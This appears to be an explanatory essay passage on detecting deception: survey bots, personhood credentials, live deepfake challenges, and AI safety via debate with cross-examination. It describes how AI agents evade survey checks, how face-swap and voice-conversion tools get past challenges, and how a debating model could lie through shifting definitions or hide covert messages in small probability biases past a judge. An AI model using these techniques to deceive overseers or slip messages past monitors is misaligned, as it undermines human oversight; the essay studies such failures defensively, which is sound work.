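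The share of online respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research, to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of them were people. If the checks caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of people online too, about 3.7% of the Prolific respondents were agents, and nearly two-fifths of those who failed were people. The checks may wrongly flag a larger share of people online, where they answer unsupervised and may paste text or look things up. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* also describes earlier cases in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who knew little English and were answering for money.

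Many respondents fall somewhere between fully honest and fully automated. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. The checks that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used may miss a person who takes only some answers from a model.

The same researchers asked outside experts to build agents that could escape detection. The checks caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew every check and could practise on the survey. However, this agent did not try to get past reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

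At those prices the checks deter anyone who answers surveys for the pay, but not someone who wants to change a result. Westwood calculated that in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. Running the expensive agent 52 times would cost about $324.

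That person would also need accounts that the pollster happened to sample. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that getting those accounts is the hard part. Platforms such as Prolific keep a history for each respondent, check devices, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and Westwood never tested whether his agent could go undetected there. (One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply.) Their argument is plausible but also untested. If it is right, the deceiver's main difficulty is obtaining identities rather than answering questions.

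### Making a second identity scarce

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has enrolled only once. The best-known example is World ID, from a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. To enrol, a person looks into a device that turns the pattern of their iris into a code. The system compares this code with those of everyone already enrolled and rejects the person if it finds a match. Otherwise, the person's phone stores a secret key.

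When the person opens an account, the website receives a mathematical proof that they hold a valid credential, without learning which one. It also receives a number computed from the secret key and the website's name. The number is always the same on that website, so the website can immediately detect a second account opened with the same credential. The number differs between websites, so they can't compare numbers to track someone.

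An honest person enrols for a credential once, but someone who wants a thousand accounts on one website needs a thousand people's credentials. If people would sell theirs for $20 each, the accounts would cost $20,000, whereas passing a two-second proof of work a thousand times would cost less than two cents. A credential does little to stop a deceiver who needs only one account, or a person who enrols honestly and then lets software do everything.

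Because people can sell their credentials, the sale price limits what a deceiver has to spend, much as human solving services limit the cost of passing CAPTCHAs. A website can't detect whether the enrolled person still controls the key, and the poorest holders may sell cheaply. The privacy protection also helps the buyer, because different websites can't detect that they have received the same credential. A buyer who uses each $20 credential on a hundred websites pays 20 cents per account.

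Theft gives a deceiver the same access and may lock the victim out. The issuer can cancel a stolen credential and let its owner enrol again, but a thief can then try to abuse the recovery process.

The credential burdens honest people in other ways too. Someone who lives far from a scanner, or whose eyes it can't read, can't pass the check on any website that requires the credential, whereas a person who fails a CAPTCHA can usually try another. If an issuer keeps iris codes and they leak, people can't change them. If websites ask for a name along with the credential, the separate numbers no longer protect anyone's privacy.

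Credentials could also help honest people who are turned away by CAPTCHAs because they use agents. World introduced identity verification for AI agents in October 2026, according to a TechRadar article on identity checks for Zoom calls (Hale, 2026). Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, is working with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify on a protocol to replace CAPTCHAs, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026). *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) describes what appears to be the same protocol, which was still not in use at the end of July. Manic points out that websites will have to decide separately whether a visitor is a person and whether an agent has permission to be there.

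### Punishing failure

If identities are scarce, a verifier can also punish a failed test by closing the account. Suppose a survey platform pays $1 per survey, a new identity costs a deceiver $20, and the platform bans anyone who fails a check. In the experiment by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, the best-performing commercial agent failed two-thirds of its runs even with a person's help. At that rate, it would complete an average of half a survey per identity, so the deceiver would earn 50 cents for every $20 spent.

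An honest person who fails 2.4% of the time would be banned after about 42 surveys on average. The ban would hurt that person, who has only one identity, more than the deceiver, who can buy another.

Banning only people who fail two surveys in a row protects honest people much better. If failures are independent, an honest person lasts about 1,800 surveys on average. The agent lasts fewer than four and earns about $1.25, still far less than the price of a new identity. But failures may not be independent. Someone whose ordinary typing looks automatic could fail two in a row in the first week.

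## Do live challenges still expose a faked face or voice?

Bans and scarce identities deter people who have to pass a test many times, but someone impersonating a particular person on a call may need to pass only once. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) cites a finance worker who sent $25 million after a video call with a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation) of a chief financial officer.

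During a call, a bank clerk or worried relative can check for a faked face or voice by asking the caller to do something chosen at random, such as turning their head, covering their mouth or humming a tune. A real person can do this in a few seconds without preparing. A system that fakes a face or voice has to produce images or sounds unlike most of its training data, fast enough to keep the conversation going.

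### Recordings and live swaps

Random requests work well against replay, in which the deceiver plays back a recording of the victim. If the verifier picks three different gestures from a list of twenty and asks for them in a random order, there are 6,840 possible sequences, so a recording made in advance will almost never show the right one.

In a live swap, an impostor follows the instructions on camera while software replaces their face with the victim's in every frame. Voice converters do the same for speech. Unpredictable requests alone don't stop a live swap, because the impostor hears each request and responds to it. An earlier system, rtCAPTCHA, asked callers to read random text aloud, on the assumption that nobody could generate the victim's face and voice quickly enough. Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deepfake CAPTCHA* that an impostor can now read the text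 through a voice converter.

A verifier who checks only that the head turned learns that a person is present, but not who it is. CAPTCHAs have a similar weakness when a hired worker solves them.

To expose a live face swap, a challenge must make the software produce errors that the verifier can detect. Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) explain in *GOTCHA* why a challenge might do this. A typical face-swapping system finds the face, locates the eyes, nose and mouth, generates the victim's face in the same position, and blends it onto the impostor's head. It has to do this about 15 times a second, which leaves about 67 milliseconds per frame and no time to correct mistakes.

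Each step also works well only on inputs similar to its training data. Mittal and colleagues trained four versions of a face model, each on a video of a person moving their head in a different direction, and each worked well only near its own direction. A fifth version, trained on all four directions, worked for all of them.

The deceiver therefore needs more footage of the victim, more computing power, and the skill to combine them. A victim with hours of varied public video is easier to imitate than one with three photographs.

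### Checking realism, identity, task and time

*DF-Captcha* (Mirsky, 2022) proposed sending suspicious callers a recorded request to do something such as drop an object, fold a shirt, press on their nose or sing part of a song. Software would then check only the few seconds containing the response for anything unlike genuine people's attempts.

Yasur, Mirsky and colleagues developed this idea into D-CAPTCHA, which applies four checks to each response and requires the caller to pass all of them. The realism check tests for distortion. The identity check compares the voice with a sample from earlier in the call, in case the impostor stops using the converter during the task. The task check confirms that the caller did what the verifier asked, since a caller who does nothing produces no distortion. The time check requires the response to begin within about a second, which rules out better but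 slower software.

To test the system, Yasur and colleagues recorded 20 volunteers performing nine tasks, then ran the recordings through the most convincing of five voice converters. They set the realism, identity and task checks so that each would wrongly flag about 1% of genuine responses, and did not evaluate the time check. Together, the three checks were right 91 to 100% of the time, depending on the task. At the same 1% setting, the best detector of ordinary fake speech was right 71% of the time.

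Distortion probably accounts for only part of this improvement. The same detector did worse on every task than on ordinary speech, and its AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.538 when people talked and clapped at once. Another detector's AUC rose from 0.949 to 0.978 on that task. Some detectors may have done worse because a real person talking while clapping also sounds unlike the recordings used to train them. The identity and task checks probably contributed much of the gain, but the identity check was weaker on humming and coughing, which reveal little about whose voice it is.

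### Covered faces and reflections in the eye

For *GOTCHA*, Mittal and colleagues filmed 47 people performing eight tasks and made about 56,000 fakes with three 2022-era face-swapping systems. Human ratings of a sample of the videos separated fakes from genuine videos with an AUC of 0.886. An automatic score had an AUC of 0.801, but it compared each fake with a genuine video of the same person doing the same task, which a verifier on a call wouldn't have.

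Covering the face with a hand was the most effective task. The software failed to reproduce the gesture in roughly nine out of ten fakes, often because it drew the victim's face over the hand.

Mittal and colleagues then spent about three weeks training a stronger system, with more varied footage of the victim and a component that separates the face from objects in front of it. The system handled several tasks well, especially those that covered the face. But after four tasks in a row, raters gave its videos an average fakeness score of nearly 90%, compared with a cut-off of 37% for single tasks. Even one task had raised the scores of genuine videos by 12%, so a longer sequence may also lead to more honest callers being rejected.

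In *Detection of Real-Time Deepfakes in Video Conferencing*, Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022) designed a check that only requires the caller to look at the screen. The verifier briefly displays a shape, such as a diamond, and a webcam can pick up its reflection in a real cornea, the clear front of the eye. The two deepfake systems they tested generated eyes without this reflection. An impostor could add a predictable shape to the fake video, so Guo and colleagues recommend random patterns, or text such as the date and time of the meeting.

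By Guo and colleagues' formula, the reflection of a pattern 14.5 cm high, viewed from 30 cm away, covers only about 16 by 16 pixels of a 720-line webcam image. Its height and width shrink roughly with the square of the distance, so at 60 cm it covers only about 4 by 4 pixels, hardly enough to tell a diamond from a circle. The researchers tested two people, both about 30 cm from the screen, which is closer than many people sit.

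### The Brno experiment

In October 2026, Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology published a test of random gestures against newer face-swapping tools. Six volunteers recorded 108 video sessions, 36 as themselves and 36 with each of two public tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. They impersonated 24 people in all.

In each session, the participant sat still for two seconds, then performed five to nine random actions, including head movements, facial expressions, covering part of the face, and combinations such as covering the mouth while turning left. A detector trained on neither tool scored the frames. Its AUC was 0.878 for the still period and 0.988 for the average across all the actions, a gain of 0.110 (95% CI 0.032 to 0.161).

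The gestures may not deserve all the credit for this gain. The score for sitting still comes from a single two-second period, while the other score averages at least five periods, and averaging more footage makes a noisy score more reliable. A fairer comparison would have people sit still for as long as they move. When Firc and colleagues compared single actions with sitting still, the differences in AUC were smaller:

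| Action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Facial expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Head movement | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

All but one of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the exception, covering part of the face made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect than sitting still did. This result could also be due to chance, because if no gesture had any effect and the eight comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would look like a real difference.

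An optional mask in FaceFusion may explain the loss, however. The software in *GOTCHA* often drew the fake face over the hand. FaceFusion's mask leaves objects in front of the face out of the swap, so the impostor's real hand stays visible. The gesture then no longer causes an obvious error, and it presumably also hides part of the fake face from the detector. Firc and colleagues always ran FaceFusion with the mask on, so they could not isolate its effect.

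### Response time as evidence

Covering the face still helped by slowing the impostor down. Firc and colleagues measured how long their system took to confirm each action. The median was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. All six volunteers took longer with a face swap, typically by about a second.

The average response time in a session had an AUC of 0.732. Face-covering actions gave the weakest visual evidence against FaceFusion, but response time for these actions alone had an AUC of 0.800, the highest of any category.

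The measured delay includes both the person's reaction time and the time needed to generate and transmit the swapped video, and the experiment can't separate the two. Faster hardware would shorten the delay. An honest caller with a slow connection or stiff shoulders might look more like an impostor. Firc and colleagues excluded sessions that ran out of time and kept no count of them, so the real difference between honest callers and impostors could be larger or smaller than they measured.

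### What six volunteers can show

The complete system, which combined visual evidence with a time limit for each action, rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%) and accepted 2 of 72 fake ones (2.8%). A bank using it could have a higher false reject rate, because it would also turn away genuine customers who ran out of time.

Thirty-six sessions are too few to measure that rate precisely. If the sessions were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25%. The range is probably wider, because the sessions come from only six people and so are not fully independent. If the bank wrongly rejected 11.1% of honest callers and one caller in a thousand were an impostor, it would turn away more than a hundred honest callers for each impostor it stopped.

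An acceptance rate of 2.8% means an impostor would need about 36 attempts per success on average, if attempts were independent. Those attempts might take a few days, which wouldn't deter someone hoping to steal $25 million.

All six volunteers responded more slowly with face swaps, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the swaps had no effect on response time. The AUC across gestures also stayed between 0.983 and 0.998 whichever volunteer Firc and colleagues left out. These results are good evidence that these two tools left detectable traces on this equipment, but weak evidence about which gesture works best or how the system would perform on the public. All six volunteers belonged to the same broad ethnic group, were between 24 and 51 years old, and sat in diffuse daylight.

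### Is it easier to invent challenges than to improve fakes?

Mirsky argued that adding new challenges is much easier than developing better deepfakes, because the impostor's models would have to become expert at every task. Frankovits and Mirsky (2023), in *Discussion Paper*, recommended challenging callers instead of searching a call's content for flaws, which they called "a losing battle" because perfect deepfakes seemed inevitable. But D-CAPTCHA's realism check also looks for flaws, so challenges help only while some tasks still produce flaws in the deepfake.

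A later voice experiment, *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024), directly tested Mirsky's claim. It tried 20 tasks on recordings of 100 people, using a newer voice converter called FreeVC, and found that six of the nine D-CAPTCHA tasks were no longer effective. Coughing, clapping, imitating an accent and changing speed had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.67. The two groups scored responses differently, which may explain part of the drop. A better general model overcame several tasks at once, so an impostor with FreeVC didn't have to master them one at a time.

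The same experiment gives Mirsky some support, because ten of the 20 tasks worked. The AUC was 0.92 for whispering and 0.97 for both cupping a hand over the mouth and reading foreign words. The ten tasks averaged 0.887, compared with 0.56 for ordinary speech. A verifier could therefore have replaced the failed tasks with these.

But finding those ten challenges took 18,600 genuine recordings and 1.6 million fakes, and half the candidates were of little use. Finding out whether a challenge works takes a large experiment, which the verifier has to repeat as the tools change. A verifier who chose hand covering because of *GOTCHA* and never retested it might have done better against FaceFusion by asking callers to sit still.

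Impostors also benefit from research not meant for fraud. Singing was one of Mirsky's original challenges, and *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) lists a 2025 competition in converting singing voices.

*PITCH* nevertheless asserts that some audio task will always defeat deepfakes, because generative models don't simulate the physics of speech. This seems too strong, since a model may not need to simulate a cupped hand if it has enough recordings of people speaking through one. The paper itself attributes the converters' failures partly to a lack of varied training data. *GOTCHA* cites the resilience of CAPTCHAs as a reason for optimism, but that reason is weaker now that free software passes most reCAPTCHA sessions.

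The results support a weaker version of Mirsky's claim. Verifiers who keep testing new tasks have so far found some that current fakes fail, but they can't assume that a task will keep working or that an impostor must overcome each one separately.

### What honest callers pay

A voice task in *PITCH* took about six seconds, and most participants said they would be willing to do the ten tasks that worked. But evaluators who listened to genuine recordings judged that about one in seven did not contain the requested task, and that more than half did not when the task was holding the nose. A strict task check would reject many of these honest callers, and people with speech impediments might fail even more often.

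Relying on a listener's judgment also burdens honest callers. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), Nicolas Müller and Wei Herng Choong had 1,768 people judge whether voices were real or fake. ValidSoft's *AI Voices Are Getting Better* (2026) reports that accuracy on fake voices was just over 70%, about the same as in 2021, but accuracy on real voices had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%, so more than a third of those judgments were wrong.

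Challenges help listeners detect faked voices, but software does better. On a difficult set of recordings in *PITCH*, people were right 52% of the time about ordinary speech, close to guessing, and 73% of the time when the speaker performed one of the ten effective tasks. Software was right 88% of the time on those tasks. Letting the software overrule people whenever it was more confident gave an accuracy of 84.5%, still below that of the software alone.

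A verifier can spare most honest callers by challenging only suspicious calls. *SENTRY* (2026) describes a detector inside the phone network that either logs a call, challenges the caller or drops the call. McConvey (2026) reports in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* that companies including Pindrop are adding continuous fraud detection to calls. Honest callers will then face a challenge only if the detector flags their voice or connection as unusual.

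*Ultrasound Watermark* (2026), published in November, proposes a check that doesn't require the caller to do anything on request. The caller's phone emits ultrasound and records its reflections from the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks. It adds this information to the call as an inaudible watermark, and the other person's phone checks that the movements match the speech. This should stop recordings and computer-generated speech, because no mouth is moving near the phone. Someone using a live voice converter moves their mouth in time with the words, so stopping them presumably depends on keeping altered audio out of the process that adds the watermark. Both people also need phones that run the system, so an honest caller without one can't pass.

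Other checks don't depend on the sound or picture. Frankovits and Mirsky suggest tracing where a call comes from, or finding out whether the supposed caller is on a call at that moment. For a call from a relative, *PITCH* recommends hanging up and calling back. This takes an honest caller about a minute, while an impostor would have to control the relative's phone, however good the fake voice is. Calling back is harder for a bank or insurer that takes millions of calls a day, so *PITCH* looks for tasks that a stranger could do in six seconds.

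## How does cross-examination make lying in a debate costly?

Calling a relative back works because the verifier has another way to reach the real person. Someone who asks a capable AI model a hard question often has no other way to check the answer. If the model reports no mistakes in a 300-page contract, that person may lack the time to read it or the training to judge it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second model attack the first one's answer. Two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner of this zero-sum game. The judge is the verifier, a model defending a true answer is the honest party, and a model defending a false one is the deceiver.

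Developers would train a model by having it debate a copy of itself. Neither has to argue for a false answer, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that both will learn to tell the truth, because each gains by exposing the other's lies. Their proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say experiments must test this claim for each kind of question.

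### Settling a long argument by checking one step

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and one model says Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska model objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali model replies that the express service takes only two weeks. Each model answers the other's last point instead of listing the merits of both places, so the judge only has to settle the point at which one of them has no reply.

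The same idea works for calculations. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The honest debater correctly says 8, and the deceiver says 9. The deceiver then has to divide its count between the two halves of the range, and says there are 5 primes from 1 to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The first half has only 4, so the honest debater challenges that count. The deceiver now says there are 3 from 1 to 5 and 2 from 6 to 10, and the honest debater challenges the second claim. The deceiver splits that count into 1 from 6 to 8 and 1 from 9 to 10. After another challenge, it has to say that either 9 or 10 is prime.

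The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the total and that the last number isn't prime. The deceiver can choose where to put the extra prime but can't leave it out, because the parts must add up. Each challenge halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a million takes 20 challenges.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A judge who can do only quick calculations can settle the problems in the class NP by checking a proposed solution. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Even in the example about primes, the honest debater has to know the true count for every range the deceiver mentions.

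Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the few pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. When the deceiver had to name its digit in advance, the judge picked the right answer 88.9% of the time after six pixels and 85.2% after four. When the deceiver could change its answer during the game, those figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

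This suggests that commitment makes lying harder, but the judge's task also differed between the two games. The judge chose between two digits when the deceiver named one, and among all ten when it didn't. The easier choice probably explains part of the improvement.

### Changing definitions during a debate

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how one person defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and another defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The early debates had few rules, and even clever judges who spent about an hour could not reliably pick the right answer. Deceivers ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new questions of their own.

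The team then made the debaters pick one disputed claim at a time and argue only about that, as in the prime example. Each argument could be at most 250 characters. Deceivers responded by using vague terms and deciding later what they had meant.

One debate concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The deceiver argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the water doesn't spill because the ice is only filling space that the air took up before. If "the iceberg" includes the air, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the iceberg doesn't displace more. The deceiver used whichever meaning suited the part under attack.

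A deceiver could use the same trick to miscount the primes up to 10. They might say that there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 between 5 and 10, for a total of 5. Both counts are correct if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, but then the total counts the prime 5 twice.

An honest debater could explain this to the judge, but in the physics debates such explanations took up too much space and were hard to follow. The judge couldn't simply punish vagueness either, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will sometimes be vague too.

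### Questioning a copy

Barnes and colleagues responded with a rule they called cross-examination. A debater may ask a question of at most 200 characters about anything the opponent wrote earlier. The answer comes from a copy of the opponent from just after it wrote that text, which has no access to the later debate. The questioner can ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge, who doesn't have to read the rest.

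In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copies all say no, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they all say yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If they disagree or refuse to answer, the honest debater shows that to the judge.

An honest debater can answer these questions easily because its argument had one meaning, which the later debate doesn't change. A deceiver's best answer depends on which part of the argument its opponent will attack, and the copy doesn't have that information. The deceiver therefore has to settle every detail of its false argument at the start, which fixes the flaw in one place.

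Developers can easily do this with a language model by removing the later messages from its input and asking it the question. People can't forget a conversation on request, so Barnes and colleagues suggested two substitutes for human debaters. In the first, the debaters replay the debate from an earlier round whenever one of them gives an unexpected answer, which works only if both act in good faith.

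The second substitute uses teams of two. One member of each team debates while the partners wait outside. A debater who thinks an opponent has changed a definition can call in the opponent's partner, who sees only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question as the opponent. The accuser's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the partner outside. If the guess is correct, the accuser's team wins the debate.

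### Objections to the rule

The researchers had not yet tried the version with teams of two, and readers quickly found problems with it. The accuser's partner can guess and be right half the time, so a team that expects to lose has an incentive to accuse its opponent even if the opponent has done nothing wrong. An accusation also lets the accuser's partner read the whole debate, so a team in trouble could make one just to brief its second member.

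One reader suggested asking yes-or-no questions and letting the accuser win if the two partners' answers differ, so that nobody has to guess. But the accuser could ask a question so obscure that two honest partners might well disagree. Another reader pointed out that the partners could agree to say "yes" to everything.

Most of these problems come from using people as substitutes for copies, but another objection applies to models too. Barnes and colleagues assumed that each debater knows everything the other knows, since they are copies of one model. The honest debater can then predict how the deceiver's copies will answer and plan its attack. A reader objected that two copies needn't know the same things, because each may use its computing time on its own side of the argument. Someone in the discussion suggested having both debaters share internal calculations as well as a trained model,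 but said the details were uncertain.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might never settle on a stable strategy. A deceiver does best if its answers are consistent with those of its own copies but hard for its opponent to predict. These two aims conflict when the opponent is another copy of the same model.

They considered cross-examination promising because it helped in several practical examples, not because they had measured how much it improved judges' accuracy.

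### A protocol for uncertain judgements

Every step in the prime example has a definite answer, but people often disagree about whether a contract clause is fair or a study is sound. The early theory also assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so it didn't show that an honest model with limited resources could win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a protocol that deals with both problems. "Doubly efficient" means that honest debaters need a manageable amount of computing, and the judge needs far less. Everyone first agrees on a procedure that would answer the question, in which some steps ask for a human judgement. One debater, the prover, claims that the procedure would probably end in "yes". The other, the cross-examiner, disputes this. They go through the procedure one step at a time:

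1. The prover states the probability that a person would say yes at this step, given the earlier answers that the step depends on.
2. The debaters jointly draw a random number, which turns this probability into a yes or a no.
3. The cross-examiner either accepts the step, and the debate moves on, or stops the debate.
4. If the cross-examiner stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to people many times. The prover wins if the share who say yes is close enough to the stated probability, and loses otherwise.
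5. If the cross-examiner never stops the debate, the answer at the last step is the verdict.

The random draw keeps the prover from choosing the more useful answer when people might say either yes or no. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and neither copy sees the other number. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.62 and 0.81 sum to 1.43, which leaves 0.43. If the prover gave yes a probability of 0.75, the answer is yes, because 0.43 is below 0.75. The result is random if at least one of the two numbers is truly random.

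Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The procedure is to find the relevant studies, leave out those with clear flaws, and combine the rest. Suppose the prover leaves out a study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the cross-examiner stops the debate there, people judge only that study. If only 40% of them see a clear flaw, the prover loses the whole debate.

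### How stable the procedure has to be

A deceiver could try to get around this check by misstating every probability slightly. Each error might be too small for the judge to detect, but a thousand of them could change the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz, a kind of stability. If the probability of a yes at each step changes by at most some amount, the probability that the whole procedure ends in yes can change by at most *K* times that amount.

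Suppose a procedure asks people 1,000 questions and its verdict is yes only if every answer is yes. If people are certain to answer yes each time, the verdict is certain to be yes. If the probability of a yes to each question drops to 99.9%, the probability of a yes verdict drops to 37%. *K* is about 1,000 here, so the procedure is very unstable. Now suppose the procedure instead asks one of the 1,000 questions at random and uses the answer as its verdict. The same drop on every question lowers the probability of a yes verdict by only 0.1 percentage points, so *K* is 1.

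The judge has to measure human opinion more precisely when *K* is larger, and the number of human answers needed grows with the square of *K*. If *K* stays the same, that number doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the amount of human judgement as constant, but it is very large. When *K* is 1, their formula requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question.

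That number mostly reflects the generous margins in their proof. When *K* is 1, errors of 12 percentage points at every step can raise the chance of a wrong verdict from 33% to at most 45%, which is still below half. About 500 answers are enough to tell errors of that size from none. With these looser margins, the judge needs about 500 times the square of *K*:

| *K* | Human answers with the published margins | With looser margins |
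|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | 500 |
| 10 | 2 billion | 50,000 |
| 100 | 200 billion | 5 million |

By comparison, people could go through a million-step procedure by answering at most a million questions. Even with the looser margins, a debate about such a procedure saves human effort only if *K* is below about 45. *K* would be too high in a long chain of reasoning where every step must be right.

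Honest debaters have to do much more work than the judge, but they predict human answers instead of asking people. The honest prover and the honest cross-examiner each estimate the probability at every step. With the published margins, a million steps and a *K* of 1, each debater needs about 80 million simulated answers per step. The total number of simulated answers grows slightly faster than the number of steps, and with the square of *K*.

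A deceiver can make up its numbers without computing them, so lying may take less computing than honesty in this protocol. The penalty for lying is losing the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side wins at least 60% of debates, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A judge who repeats the debate about 70 times and accepts the majority result will be right more than 95% of the time.

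The guarantee requires the debaters to predict human judgement very accurately. The argument must also consist of steps that people could check given enough time. The protocol doesn't apply if the true answer depends on reasoning that a model can't write out this way. It also treats human judgement as the standard of truth, so it can't correct a mistake that most people make.

### Biases too small to stop

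A debater can also misuse the margin of error without trying to change the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a prover that must show a bridge is unsafe. The prover can do so truthfully while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge never asked about.

They showed that a prover in the 2023 protocol can shift each probability slightly to convey such a message and still win about as often as an honest prover. With the published margins and a *K* of 1, their proof covers shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points. A single shift of that size reveals almost nothing, but shifts over several million steps can together reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question.

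Holland and colleagues suggest letting the cross-examiner also challenge the average error over many recent steps, since averaging cancels out random errors and leaves any deliberate bias visible. By their formula, a check over 256 steps would expose a constant shift of 0.04 points. A prover with that bias would win less than 1% of the time, while an honest one would still win at least 60%. However, the human judge has to examine all 256 steps instead of one. The check also catches only a steady bias in one direction, and a prover might find other ways to send a message.

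### Checking a million steps with 23 bits

The judge has much less to do when every step has a definite answer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits (single yes-or-no values) the judge has to read. It treats the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one.

The first debater writes down the output of every gate. The second debater either accepts this record or gives the location of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location, looks up the gate's two inputs and its output, and checks whether they fit. (Their paper calls this cross-examination too, although it involves no copies. The first debater can't change its story because it has written everything down before the challenge.)

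Specifying one gate among a million takes 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no choices can distinguish about a million possibilities. The gate's two inputs and its output take three more, so the judge reads 23 bits instead of checking a million gates. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates, plus three. A circuit with a billion gates takes 33 bits, only ten more for a computation a thousand times larger. Most of these bits just tell a human judge where to look, and the judge then has to assess only a single gate.

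The 2026 paper also proved that no method can do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge has to read at least as many bits as the logarithm of the input's length, which is about 20 for a million-bit input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say that around 20 bits are enough for an input of that length, however complex the problem, but their formula allows for more. If the judge's usual checks in a debate would take a circuit of a trillion gates, the upper limit is still only 43 bits.

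The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that whichever one is right plays perfectly. These assumptions matter little for a known circuit of a million simple gates, because an honest debater only has to compute the gates and compare the results. They matter much more for the general version of the theorem, which covers every problem in PSPACE, because some of those problems may take longer to solve than any real computer could run.

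Real debates differ from the theorem in other ways too. Unlike a logic gate, which is either right or wrong, a person's judgement of a contract clause may vary, so the 2023 protocol needs hundreds of answers or more for a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several open questions, including what happens when debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is a language model, and when the judge has to consult people about values. They also ask whether debates between real language models need as few checks as the theory predicts.

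### Whether the judge needs a second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, the right incentives, and at least one debater that tells the truth. The 2023 protocol doesn't require equal ability. The deceiver can have unlimited computing power, and the honest debater only has to be able to carry out the agreed procedure. But the protocol does need the other two assumptions, because the judge never examines a false step unless a debater points it out.

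Training may not produce an honest opponent either. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest. They worried that such judges might reward complete honesty but not partial improvements. A model that starts out lying would then have little incentive to lie less, and might never learn to be honest.

Chen and colleagues developed methods in which a single model proves its answer to the judge. Some of these methods require a robust procedure, one whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers are wrong. A deceiver then has to falsify many answers to change the result, so the judge can find a false one by checking at random. If more than 1% of the answers are false, 300 random checks will find at least one about 95% of the time. The model also has to prove mathematically that the rest of the computation follows from the answers.

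Random checks don't work if the result depends on one answer out of a million. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single prover can efficiently check every procedure of this kind. A debate can do this because the cross-examiner tells the judge which answer to check. The procedure can even have a *K* of 1, since changing the probability of the decisive answer changes the probability of the verdict by the same amount.

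The second debater is therefore most useful when a single false step could change the result and the judge is unlikely to find it alone. The honest debater must still find that step, and may fail if the deceiver has made an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with an error that neither side can feasibly locate.

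## When does a debate cost the honest side more?

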